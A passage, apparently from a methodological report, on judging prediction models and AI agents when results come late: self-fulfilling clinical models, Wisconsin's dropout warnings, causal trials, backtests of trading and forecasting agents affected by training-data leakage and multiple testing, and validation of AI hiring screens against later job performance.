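| Survivors among the 100 predicted to do badly | 40 | 10 |
| Survivors among the 100 predicted to do well | 80 | 80 |
| Correct predictions | 140 of 200 (70%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

By both measures, the model has improved. Someone who checked only its accuracy would conclude that the hospital had been right to trust it.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a plausible case. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good chance of surviving six months. It predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most. The case is hypothetical, but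 doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

Their formal results cover two kinds of patient and one treatment, which doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* if either kind of patient does worse than before. If doctors treat the patients predicted to do well, and the treatment helps both kinds, the model is always self-fulfilling, whatever its initial AUROC. It is also harmful if any patients lose a helpful treatment because of it. High accuracy before deployment doesn't rule out harm, even when measured by external validation, which tests a model on people or sites not used to build it.

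These harms do not require extreme conditions. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC had risen by more than 0.1, and harm could occur without large differences in how the two kinds of patient responded. They also worked out what a change in AUROC means in each setting:

| Whom doctors now treat | Previous practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
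|---|---|---|---|
| Patients predicted to do badly | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients predicted to do badly | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients predicted to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients predicted to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

A rise in AUROC can't be interpreted without knowing who was getting treatment before. The table applies only to the paper's simple setting, and the paper leaves open what happens with many kinds of patient or with doctors who already varied their treatment.

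Checking calibration after deployment would have caught the problem in the worked case. If the model originally gave the bad-outlook group a 40% chance of survival, it was calibrated when everyone got treatment, but afterwards only 10% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to outcomes. Calibration beforehand means that the predicted chance for each group equals its survival rate under the old treatment, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals its survival rate under the new one. The two rates must therefore be equal, so either the group's treatment did not change or the change had no effect. The theorem applies when each score belongs to only one kind of patient. If a score covered several kinds, harm to some could cancel out benefit to others, and the model would stay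 calibrated.

Retraining the model on the new results hides the damage. The retrained model would give the same group a 10% chance of survival, doctors would again withhold treatment, and 10% would survive. The model would be stable and perfectly calibrated on current data, even though 30 in every 100 people would still die unnecessarily.

The hospital could have two stable models for the same patients. Suppose it treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40%, the hospital treats the patients and 40% survive. If it predicts 10%, the hospital doesn't treat them and 10% survive. Both predictions are correct, so retraining would never move the hospital from one model to the other. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee of a single stable model does not apply, because the outcomes jump when the prediction crosses 30%. The model that predicts 10% has the lower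 performative risk, with an average squared error of 0.09 against 0.24, even though more patients die under it.

### Correct alarms that look false

A prediction can also appear wrong because it prompted someone to prevent the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which leads to drastic public health measures.

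Suppose an alarm flags 100 hospital patients as likely to get worse. Without extra care, 60 of them would get worse, but doctors respond to the alarm and only 15 do. Scoring the alarm against what happened gives 15 true alarms and 85 false ones, a positive predictive value of 15%. The correct figure is 60%, because 45 of the "false" alarms were for patients who would have got worse without the extra care. Nobody can tell those 45 patients from the 40 who would have been fine anyway.

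Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might withdraw a useful model because its accuracy has fallen. The same effect could explain part of the apparent failure of a deployed model, such as a sepsis alert, although a model can also score badly because it predicts poorly.

Retraining is particularly risky here. Suppose the alarm sounds when the predicted risk is above 50%. A model retrained on the new results would put these patients' risk at 15%, so the alarm would not sound and 60 of them would get worse. The next retraining would then bring the alarm back. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever between two wrong answers. With late results, each swing lasts at least as long as the delay, so the hospital could have a year of good results, drop the alarm, and take another year to find out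 that it was needed.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An accurate prediction helps only if someone does something useful with it. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system calculated a risk score for each student in grades 6 to 9 from more than 40 pieces of information. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that schools received a list twice a year that marked each student green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high. The department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

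In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. They found that the scores accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out, but they could not rule out that the system had no effect on graduation. The missing records make this result hard to interpret, because when a student marked red went on to graduate, the score may have been wrong or a teacher may have stepped in.

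The researchers also questioned whether schools needed a separate prediction for each student. Juan Perdomo, who led the study, told The Markup (2023) that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout equally reliably and offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". If most at-risk students attend a few schools, extra funding for those schools would reach most of those students without individual scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that this holds even if the individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists. So the benefit of a prediction depends on how much better people act with it than with simpler information, which accuracy does not measure.

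### When the effect is small enough to ignore

A prediction has no performative effect if nobody acts on it, or if acting on it cannot change the measured outcome. For example, when an AI system marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the mark does not affect whether the woman has cancer at that moment, so a biopsy is a fair test of it. Her survival would be a poor test because it depends on treatment. Biopsies also provide only selective labels, since few women without a suspicious scan have one.

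How much a decision changes the result also depends on its scale. A trading agent with $10,000 probably has little effect on the price of a large stock, but a fund that buys billions of dollars' worth can push up the price it predicted would rise. A new agent that nearly always makes the same decisions as its predecessor will also usually change little. A hiring agent's effect may start small and grow as applicants learn which résumés it selects and rewrite theirs.

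In the theory, ordinary retraining will do when the shift in the data is small compared with how firmly the loss fixes the best model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models lie no further apart than 2Lε/γ, where ε measures the shift, γ measures how firmly the loss fixes the best model, and L is how fast the loss can change as the data change. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) makes the same point but adds that stable models can be poor substitutes for optimal ones when nobody can bound the effect in advance. One alternative it describes is to deploy random models first and measure how the data respond. With late results, this would mean making decisions at random for at least one full delay, which hospitals and employers are unlikely to accept.

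### What a causal comparison recovers

People misjudge both the deadly model and the useful alarm because they can't see what would have happened otherwise. A causal comparison estimates this from similar people who received a different decision. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. They consider a comparison of outcomes before and after deployment weaker, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

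In the alarm example, suppose the hospital also calculates scores for the second group of doctors' patients but hides them from the doctors. About 60% of the high-scoring patients in this group get worse, compared with 15% of those whose doctors see the alarm. The hospital learns that the alarm is right 60% of the time and that responding to it prevents 45 cases in every 100. By the formula for comparing two rates, about 15 high-scoring patients in each group would be enough to detect an effect this large, although a real trial would need more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The trial still does not show which patients would have got worse without the alarm.

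When a trial is impractical, a fixed cut-off can provide a comparison, known as a *regression discontinuity*. In a system like Wisconsin's, students just below and just above the line between yellow and red have almost the same risk, so a jump in graduation rates at the line would probably be caused by the red label. This measures the effect only for students near the line, and students far above it may benefit much more or not at all.

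Hospital scores complicate the method because computers recalculate them throughout a patient's stay. Researchers sometimes use each patient's highest score, and *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines the problems this causes. If an alarm sounds at a score of 7, a patient who reaches 7 may get treatment that stops the score from climbing to 9. The highest score then partly depends on the treatment, so patients with the same highest score may not have been equally ill to begin with.

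Van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest building models that predict what would happen under each possible decision. In the hospital example, such a model would give the bad-outlook patients a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 10% without it. If the other group's chances were 80% and 75%, and the hospital could treat only 100 people, treating the bad-outlook group would leave 115 survivors, compared with 90 if it treated the other group. But if the hospital had always treated everyone, it could not learn the chances of survival without treatment from its own records.

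## Testing an agent on past decisions

A *backtest* runs an agent on past decisions whose results are already known. It avoids the wait for new results, so a company that would need 25 months to judge a hiring agent on new hires could score it on old ones in an afternoon. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose past decisions with known results, including ones that went badly.
2. Collect only the information that people could have had on the date of each decision.
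3. Hide everything that happened afterwards.
4. Ask the agent to choose.
5. Score its choices against the results, and against a simple alternative such as what people chose at the time.

Selective labels limit the first step, because nobody can score the agent's choice when it prefers an applicant whom the company rejected. The company can still check whether the agent ranks past hires who succeeded above those who failed. Investors can score choices they did not make, because they know the later prices of stocks they did not buy. But they have to include companies that went bankrupt. A test that starts in 2004 with today's list of large companies contains only companies that survived, so almost any strategy would look good.

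The second step takes more work for an agent that searches the web. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes an archive frozen at 1 July 2026. It holds about 20.1 million news pages captured before that date and, for 684 Wikipedia articles, the last version before it. The search ranking has to be frozen too. A live search engine may put an old article about a small bank at the top because the bank later collapsed, so the ranking can hint at the collapse even if the article doesn't. Date filters are not a safe substitute for a frozen archive. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays news to agents day by day, reports faults in the date filters of commercial search tools and uses its own archive of 7.36 million articles instead.

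An archive is smaller than the web the agent would use in practice. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore lets the agent use the live web, with a language model removing anything that was written after the decision date or that reveals the answer. This is closer to real working conditions, but a single page the filter misses can give the answer away.

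### When the model already knows what happened

Even with a frozen archive, a language model can recall outcomes from its training data, a problem called *leakage*. Those data end at a *cutoff* date and may cover anything that happened before it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak. On the next trading day the shares rose by as much as 318%, and the press covered the story so heavily that Llama 3.3 almost certainly encountered it in training. If the model is given the headline and predicts a rise, it may have inferred the rise from the news or just recalled it.

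*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, which had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. It compared the agents' results in six months of 2021 with their results in the second half of 2024, when the market rose by almost the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). In the later period, their total returns were 50–72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower. Two other tests suggest that memory was a cause. Three leading models scored over 85% on 2,000 questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators given to the agents, 69–82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

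The size of the drop is weaker evidence than it seems. Half a year of returns gives a Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents shared a model and a market, so they could easily have been lucky or unlucky together. Scores can also fall after a cutoff without any leakage, because a model's training data is more informative about the world near the cutoff than about the world a year later. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions.

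Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, however many questions the test contains. If a model's average squared error before its cutoff is 0.15, leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85. To narrow this range, they suggest looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, where memorised answers stop but legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They also suggest comparing the model with an older one whose cutoff came before all the questions. Suppose the newer model's error rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the older model's error on the same questions rises from 0.18 to 0.21. The older model can't have memorised any answers, so 0.03 of the newer model's rise comes from the questions and their timing, and the other 0.02 is leakage. This assumes that both models' legitimate knowledge fades in the same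 way. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious in a simple comparison of scores before and after the cutoff.

A little leakage can still distort a score. Suppose an honest forecast is H, the outcome Y is 1 or 0, and leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

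If a model's forecast gives weight w to a leaked outcome and the remaining weight to the forecast it would have made without the leak, its squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² of what it would have been. Suppose an event happened and the model would have forecast 60% without the leak, for a squared error of 0.16. If w is one half, the model forecasts 80% and the error is 0.04, which is three-quarters lower. The distortion is greatest for events that surprised people and received a lot of coverage, such as Kodak's rise.

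### Attempts to remove leakage

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models on 470 forecasting questions and concluded that it doesn't work. The test compares questions settled before and after the cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie's objection may apply to it too. But *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also concludes that such instructions fail, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something. It proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, dating each one, and basing the prediction only on those dated early enough.

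Other researchers hide company names and dates from the model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, calls this approach "anonymization-first evaluation". But the model could still identify a company from a distinctive set of figures.

In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) try to suppress a model's memories directly. Their method finds a prompt that brings out what the model remembers about a stock, then weakens the influence of those memories on its decisions. They applied it to five small models trading five very large US companies. For the model that changed most, average returns in the period covered by its training fell by 67%. In 2025, which the models could not have memorised, the Sharpe ratios of the three larger models changed by no more than 0.10 on average. If the method had made the models worse at trading in general, the 2025 results should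 have fallen too, so most of the lost return probably came from memory.

The cleanest remedy is to use only events after the cutoff, as *FutureSim* does with 330 questions settled between January and March 2026. This works badly when results are late. Suppose a model's training data end in January, its developer releases it in July, and results take a year. At release, no decision made since the cutoff has a result. The first results arrive the following January, and by then many users will have moved to a newer model with a later cutoff.

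Leakage matters less for private records. A language model was probably not trained on a company's performance reviews, so a backtest on past hires is fairly safe from leakage unless a vendor trained the agent on that company's data. A bigger problem with such a backtest is that the company has no results for the applicants it rejected.

### The best of a thousand strategies

Backtests are easy to repeat, so someone can test many strategies and report the best one. That result will usually be impressive even if none of the strategies is better than chance.

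Over T years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio (return above cash, divided by volatility) of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.447 for five years. If someone tests 1,000 such strategies with independent results, the best Sharpe ratio will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above zero, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. Over five years, that is 3.24 × 0.447, or about 1.45.

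| Strategies tried, all without skill | Best after 1 year | Best after 5 years | Best after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.45 over five years would be excellent for a real fund. Anyone who saw only this result, and didn't know it was the best of 1,000 attempts, would calculate that luck produces one like it about once in 1,700 attempts.

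Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this. Their measure is the probability that a strategy's true ratio is above zero, after raising the bar to what luck alone would produce:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. SR is the measured ratio per period (per day, for example), SR₀ is the best ratio expected from luck given the number of trials, and n is the number of returns. The last square root adjusts for returns that do not follow a normal distribution, using their skewness g₃ and kurtosis g₄. This adjustment lowers the score of a strategy that makes small gains on most days and occasionally has a large loss.

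Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years of normally distributed daily returns. That is 0.55, or 1.23 standard deviations, above the bar of 1.45, so its deflated ratio is 89%. If it had been the only strategy tested, its deflated ratio would have been over 99.99%. With 1,000 tested, it would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 to reach 95%. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) propose a similar correction, a "haircut" on reported Sharpe ratios that depends on how many tests the researchers ran.

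Both corrections require an accurate count of the trials. The deflated ratio needs the number of *independent* trials and how much their results varied, according to CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts. With AI agents, every change of model, prompt or random seed is a trial if someone keeps the best result, and few people record them all. Similar versions count as fewer independent trials than the number of versions tested.

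The same thing happens outside finance. Suppose a company writes 50 versions of its hiring agent's instructions and scores each on 200 past hires. If every version is really right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear to be right about 77% of the time. The simplest protection is to set aside some past decisions before starting and test only the chosen version on them, once.

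### Longer tests of trading agents

Papers on AI trading agents have often used short tests on a few famous stocks. The original tests of FinMem and FinAgent, two of the best-known agents, each covered six months and five or six stocks. Li, Kim and colleagues built a testing system called FINSABER to check whether such results last (*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, 2025).

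The first test repeated part of the original one, from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain from trading Tesla stock. In the repeat, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results were still much better than holding Tesla, which lost 20%, but they show how much a single six-month result can change when the test is repeated.

They then tested both agents on data from 2004 to 2024. For each period, they chose new stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later disappeared from the market. The first two columns below are for stocks chosen at random. The other columns show the Sharpe ratio averaged over several ways of choosing stocks, in years when the S&P 500 rose or fell by at least 20%.

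| Strategy | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Strongly rising years | Strongly falling years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents were too cautious when prices rose and too aggressive when they fell. FinAgent earned a higher return than buy and hold (14.0% against 9.9%) on stocks that had recently risen, but its Sharpe ratio was lower, and neither agent showed significant alpha. The negative result is more convincing because Li, Kim and colleagues left leakage in the test, which should have helped the agents.

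These agents used older models, so the result does not rule out skill in newer ones. Wang's 2026 runs with six newer models also showed no significant alpha, but the test periods were too short to rule out a modest edge.

### Choosing a direction in technical work

Software and research projects contain many decisions where the options look equally reasonable at the time. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns such decisions into a backtest of 502 questions. In each question, a model sees a task, an agent's work up to the decision point, or *fork*, and two possible directions.

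In one question, an agent has to repair a damaged language model. It can either retrain just the damaged part or look for a better way to rescale it. One agent tried retraining and brought the model's error down from about 10.5 to 7.4. Another tried rescaling and reached only 10.1, so retraining is the right answer.

That fork comes from two attempts at the same task that diverged, and the right answer is the direction taken by the attempt with the better outcome. The other kind comes from a single attempt in which an agent took one direction, hit an observable failure, and then succeeded with another direction, which is the right answer. Pan and colleagues started with 3,809 recorded attempts at software and machine-learning tasks. They removed questions that all four judging models could answer from the wording alone. Of the rest, they kept only those where all four models agreed with the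 answer after seeing the full record. Two human reviewers who saw the outcomes agreed with the answer in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear preference.

Each model sees every question twice, with the options in both orders, and has to be right both times, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead someone would have to look to justify the answer:

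| When the right answer becomes clear | Questions | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints so far are enough | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| After the next step | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| After more work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

More reasoning helped little, if at all. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 2.2 points.

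The bottom row may partly reflect how the researchers found the questions. A model that guessed but kept its guess when the options were swapped would score about 50%, not 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer with the order on only 54 of the 502 questions, so on most of the 69 hardest it probably chose the worse direction in both orders. About two-thirds of those 69 come from attempts where an agent had already made the mistake, so they are likely to contain tempting wrong answers. Wrong answers may be less tempting in ordinary long-term decisions.

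Pan and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on these forks. A copy of the model that was given the right answer wrote out its reasoning, and the model learned to reproduce that reasoning without the answer. Its accuracy on software tasks it had not trained on rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Giving its choices as advice to another agent raised that agent's success rate on 41 software tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. The rate was 39.0% when all the advice was correct.

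This is a large gain, but the advice covered forks found in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks. On a new project, nobody has a list of the decisions that will matter or two good options for each. The experiment also had no group that received random advice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pointing out the forks.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Before starting a project, a laboratory has to choose between ideas without knowing which will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two ideas from AI papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search papers published before its knowledge cutoff. It was right on 77% of 1,585 later pairs. Without this training, it was right about half the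 time.

They also recruited 25 researchers and had five judge each of 45 pairs in their own area. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the AI system on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, chosen after seeing the scores, were right 60.0% of the time. With only 45 pairs, a gap of seven could easily be luck, so the result suggests that the system is at least competitive with experts but doesn't establish that it is better.

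The strictest test used 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about. The system was right on 21, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 12. The drop from 77% could also be chance, or published papers could be easier to predict because authors mostly publish ideas that worked.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that a much smaller model can learn the task. They collected 11,488 pairs from public benchmark rankings. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. But their main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it tests prediction less well than Wen and colleagues' later pairs do. They report that the skill also transferred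 to newer ideas from other fields.

In both studies, "better" means a higher benchmark score. A laboratory might use such a model to decide which of 100 cheap experiments to run first. The laboratory would have much less reason to trust the model with a three-year research programme, whose value may not show up in any benchmark.

### What a good score justifies

Leakage and selection usually make an agent look better than it is, so a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one. An agent that loses to a buy-and-hold strategy, even though it may have already seen the outcomes, is a poor candidate for managing real money. A win justifies testing the agent on live cases with little at stake.

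A good score on past decisions may not hold for new ones if the mix of decisions has changed. Suppose a hiring agent is right for 80% of junior roles and 50% of senior ones. If four-fifths of the past vacancies were junior, it scores 74%. If only three in ten new vacancies are junior, the same agent will be right 59% of the time. The company can calculate this in advance if it scored the two kinds of role separately and the agent's accuracy on each has not changed.

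It can't make that adjustment if the roles themselves have changed, for example if new software now does half of a junior employee's work. More of the old records would not help, because they describe a job that no longer exists. A backtest also leaves out the agent's own effect. A simulated fund's purchases don't move past prices, and past applicants didn't tailor their résumés to this agent.

Before relying on a score, the company should therefore look at the agent's worst period as well as its average. FinMem's Sharpe ratio of −0.97 in falling markets would be a good reason not to let it manage a pension fund, even if its average had been excellent. If the past decisions include no period like the one the company now expects, the backtest is little reason to let the agent act alone.

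## Validating hiring screens against later job performance

Psychologists who study hiring have dealt with late results for about a century. They call the later measure of job success the *criterion*, and they *validate* a selection method by gathering evidence that it picks people who will do the job well. Employers can validate an agent that ranks résumés in this way, just as they can a typing test. Validation often takes much longer than a backtest, because the employer may have to wait for new hires to do the job before measuring their performance.

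### Three kinds of evidence

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe three kinds of evidence an employer can use to show that a selection method is related to the job. The definitions below follow those quoted in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful.

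- *Criterion-related validity* requires data showing that the method predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. For example, a company could compare applicants' interview scores with their performance a year later.
- *Content validity* requires data showing that the method's content represents important aspects of the job. A simulated call from an angry customer is a sample of customer support work.
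- *Construct validity* requires data showing that the method measures characteristics that matter for success in the job. A test of patience would need evidence that it measures patience and that patient people do the job better.

Content evidence is attractive when results are late because an employer can gather it before anyone starts work, by asking people who know the job whether the simulated call resembles a real one. But it is a poor fit for an agent that scores résumés, because a résumé is not a sample of customer support and nobody can say which part of the job a score of 87 represents. Under the Guidelines, employers also cannot rely mainly on content evidence for methods that claim to measure traits such as intelligence, personality or judgement. Most AI screens therefore need criterion-related evidence, which depends on later job performance.

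### Predictive and concurrent studies

In a *predictive study*, a company scores applicants and, after those it hires have done the job for a while, compares their scores with their performance. Ideally, the company ignores the scores when it decides whom to hire. If it uses them to reject low scorers, it never learns how those applicants would have performed (the selective labels problem).

A *concurrent study* uses the hiring screen to score current employees and compares their scores with existing performance records, so it can finish in a few weeks. But current employees differ from applicants. They may answer a question about difficult customers well because the company trained them to, and they have less reason to exaggerate than applicants do. *Better Together* (2025), which reports two experiments with AI interviews, cites research in which 60% of job seekers admitted claiming in-demand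 skills they lacked. Many of the worst hires have also already left, so the study can't show whether the screen would have detected them.

For a résumé screen, the company can score the résumés that its employees submitted when they applied. This removes the effect of training, but the worst hires may still be missing.

Either kind of study needs a reasonable number of people. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% significance level requires approximately this many:

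n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.20 between screening scores and later job performance requires data on 194 hires. A company that makes ten hires a month would need about 19 months to hire them and another 12 to observe the last person's first year, or about 31 months in total. If it then found a correlation of 0.20, the 95% interval would run from 0.06 to 0.33, so the company would know that its screen had some predictive value but little about how much.

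### Choosing a measure of success

Suppose Maria answers 90 customer calls a day, annoys a third of the callers, and leaves after five months for a better job. Tom answers 60 calls a day, gets on well with his supervisor, and stays for years. Maria is the better hire by output, but Tom is better by retention and probably by supervisor rating. An agent could predict one of these measures well and fail to predict the others.

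Supervisor ratings cover parts of the job that nobody counts, such as helping colleagues, but they are noisy and depend on what the supervisor notices and likes. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at only 0.5, a screen that correlates at 0.40 with true performance will correlate at about 0.28 (0.40 × √0.5) with one supervisor's ratings. A supervisor who has seen the agent's scores may also rate high scorers more generously, which makes the agent look more accurate than it is. The simplest protection is to hide the scores from anyone who will rate the hires.

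Output is more objective, but it depends partly on the shift someone works and the calls they happen to get. Retention is easy to record, but it doesn't distinguish people who quit from people who were dismissed. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with AI interviewers, about 59% of the employees who left did so by choice, mainly for another job, study or family reasons. The rest lost their jobs, mainly because of absence or failed performance checks. An agent trained to predict retention might therefore learn to avoid people whom other employers want to hire.

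Some studies use a criterion that arrives much sooner. In one experiment in *Better Together*, some recruiters saw a report from an AI interview as well as the résumé and its score, while others saw only the résumé and score. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants and passed or failed them, without knowing which group each applicant came from. Keeping the managers blind makes the comparison fair, but the outcome is still another interviewer's opinion. Records of whom recruiters click on or contact are weaker still because, as Zhao and Wei point out, they mix up how qualified applicants are with how visible they were and what recruiters prefer.

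### Correcting for a restricted range

A screen's scores usually have a weaker correlation with performance among hires than they would among all applicants. If a company hires only high scorers, the hires' scores are all similar, and small differences in score can't explain much of the variation in performance. This problem is called *range restriction*. A standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants, R, from the correlation among hires, r:

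R = rU/√(1 + r²(U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of hires' scores. If r is 0.20 and U is 1.5, R is 0.30/√1.05, or 0.29.

A correlation of 0.20 means that scores account for 0.20², or 4%, of the variance in hires' performance, and everything else accounts for 96%. The standard deviation of scores is 1.5 times as large among applicants, so the scores' contribution grows by a factor of 1.5², from 4 units to 9, while everything else still contributes 96. Scores then account for 9 of 105 units, so the formula gives a correlation among applicants of √(9/105), or 0.29.

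This is a modest improvement in practice. If the company hired the top-scoring half of applicants, about 59% of them would belong to the better-performing half with a correlation of 0.29, compared with 56% with a correlation of 0.20 and 50% if the company chose at random.

The formula assumes that an extra point of score adds the same amount to expected job performance at every score level, and that the variation in performance not explained by the score is as large among rejected applicants as among hires. Nobody can check either assumption for people who never had the job. The assumptions matter most when the screen is strict. If a company hires only from the top 5% of scores, U is about 2.7 and the formula raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.48, so more than half of the corrected figure comes from the correction. The 95% interval from the study of 194 hires widens to between 0.16 and 0.69.

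In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had routinely corrected too much. Reviews that combined many studies often took U from the few that reported it and applied it to all the others, including concurrent ones. But the employees in a concurrent study usually got their jobs through some method other than the test being studied, so their scores may vary almost as much as applicants' scores do. Sackett and colleagues recommended against correcting without a credible estimate of U. Their own validity estimates were lower than earlier ones for many selection methods, including tests of cognitive ability, and structured interviews had the highest estimate.

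An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company hired the best 30% of applicants and later finds a correlation of 0.20 between a test and performance. How much to correct it depends on how the company chose those people:

| How the company chose its employees | U | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| By the test itself | 1.94 | 0.37 |
| By an interview whose scores correlate 0.9 with the test | 1.57 | 0.31 |
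| By an interview whose scores correlate 0.5 with the test | 1.11 | 0.22 |

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that restriction in concurrent studies can be substantial, because employers may have hired on something closely related to the test, as in the middle row. Leaving out the correction would then understate the test's value. Sackett and colleagues answered that a correction still needs credible evidence of how restricted the scores are. Both positions are reasonable, and the right answer for a particular study depends on the degree of restriction, which the original researchers often failed to record. A company with an AI screen can avoid this problem by keeping the scores of the people it rejects, because the agent scores every applicant.

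### When the screen changes before the results arrive

If a company updates its agent every three months, the version it validates will be four updates behind by the time it has a year of performance data.

A new version that gives similar scores does not necessarily have similar validity. If the old scores have a correlation of R with performance and a correlation of c with the new scores, the new scores' correlation with performance can lie anywhere in this range:

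Rc ± √[(1 − R²)(1 − c²)]

With R at 0.29 and c at 0.95, the range runs from −0.02 to 0.57. The new version could be worthless even though its scores are almost the same as the old version's, because the small part that changed could be the part that predicted performance. Even with c at 0.99, the range is 0.15 to 0.42. The ends of each range are the worst and best cases, and most updates would probably fall near the middle. But a company that relies on an old validation study after an update is assuming, without testing, that the study still applies.

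If the company stores every application, it can test the assumption sooner with a backtest. Once last year's hires have performance reviews, it can compare those reviews with the scores that the current version gives their original résumés. Because the backtest covers only past hires, the company learns little about applicants whom only the current version would choose. A company that deliberately hires some low scorers, an approach known as hiring as exploration, gets results for a wider range of people.

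Storing applications is less useful when an AI conducts the interviews. A new version would have asked different follow-up questions and received different answers, so the company cannot rerun the old interviews with it. The company can only check how the new version scores the old transcripts.

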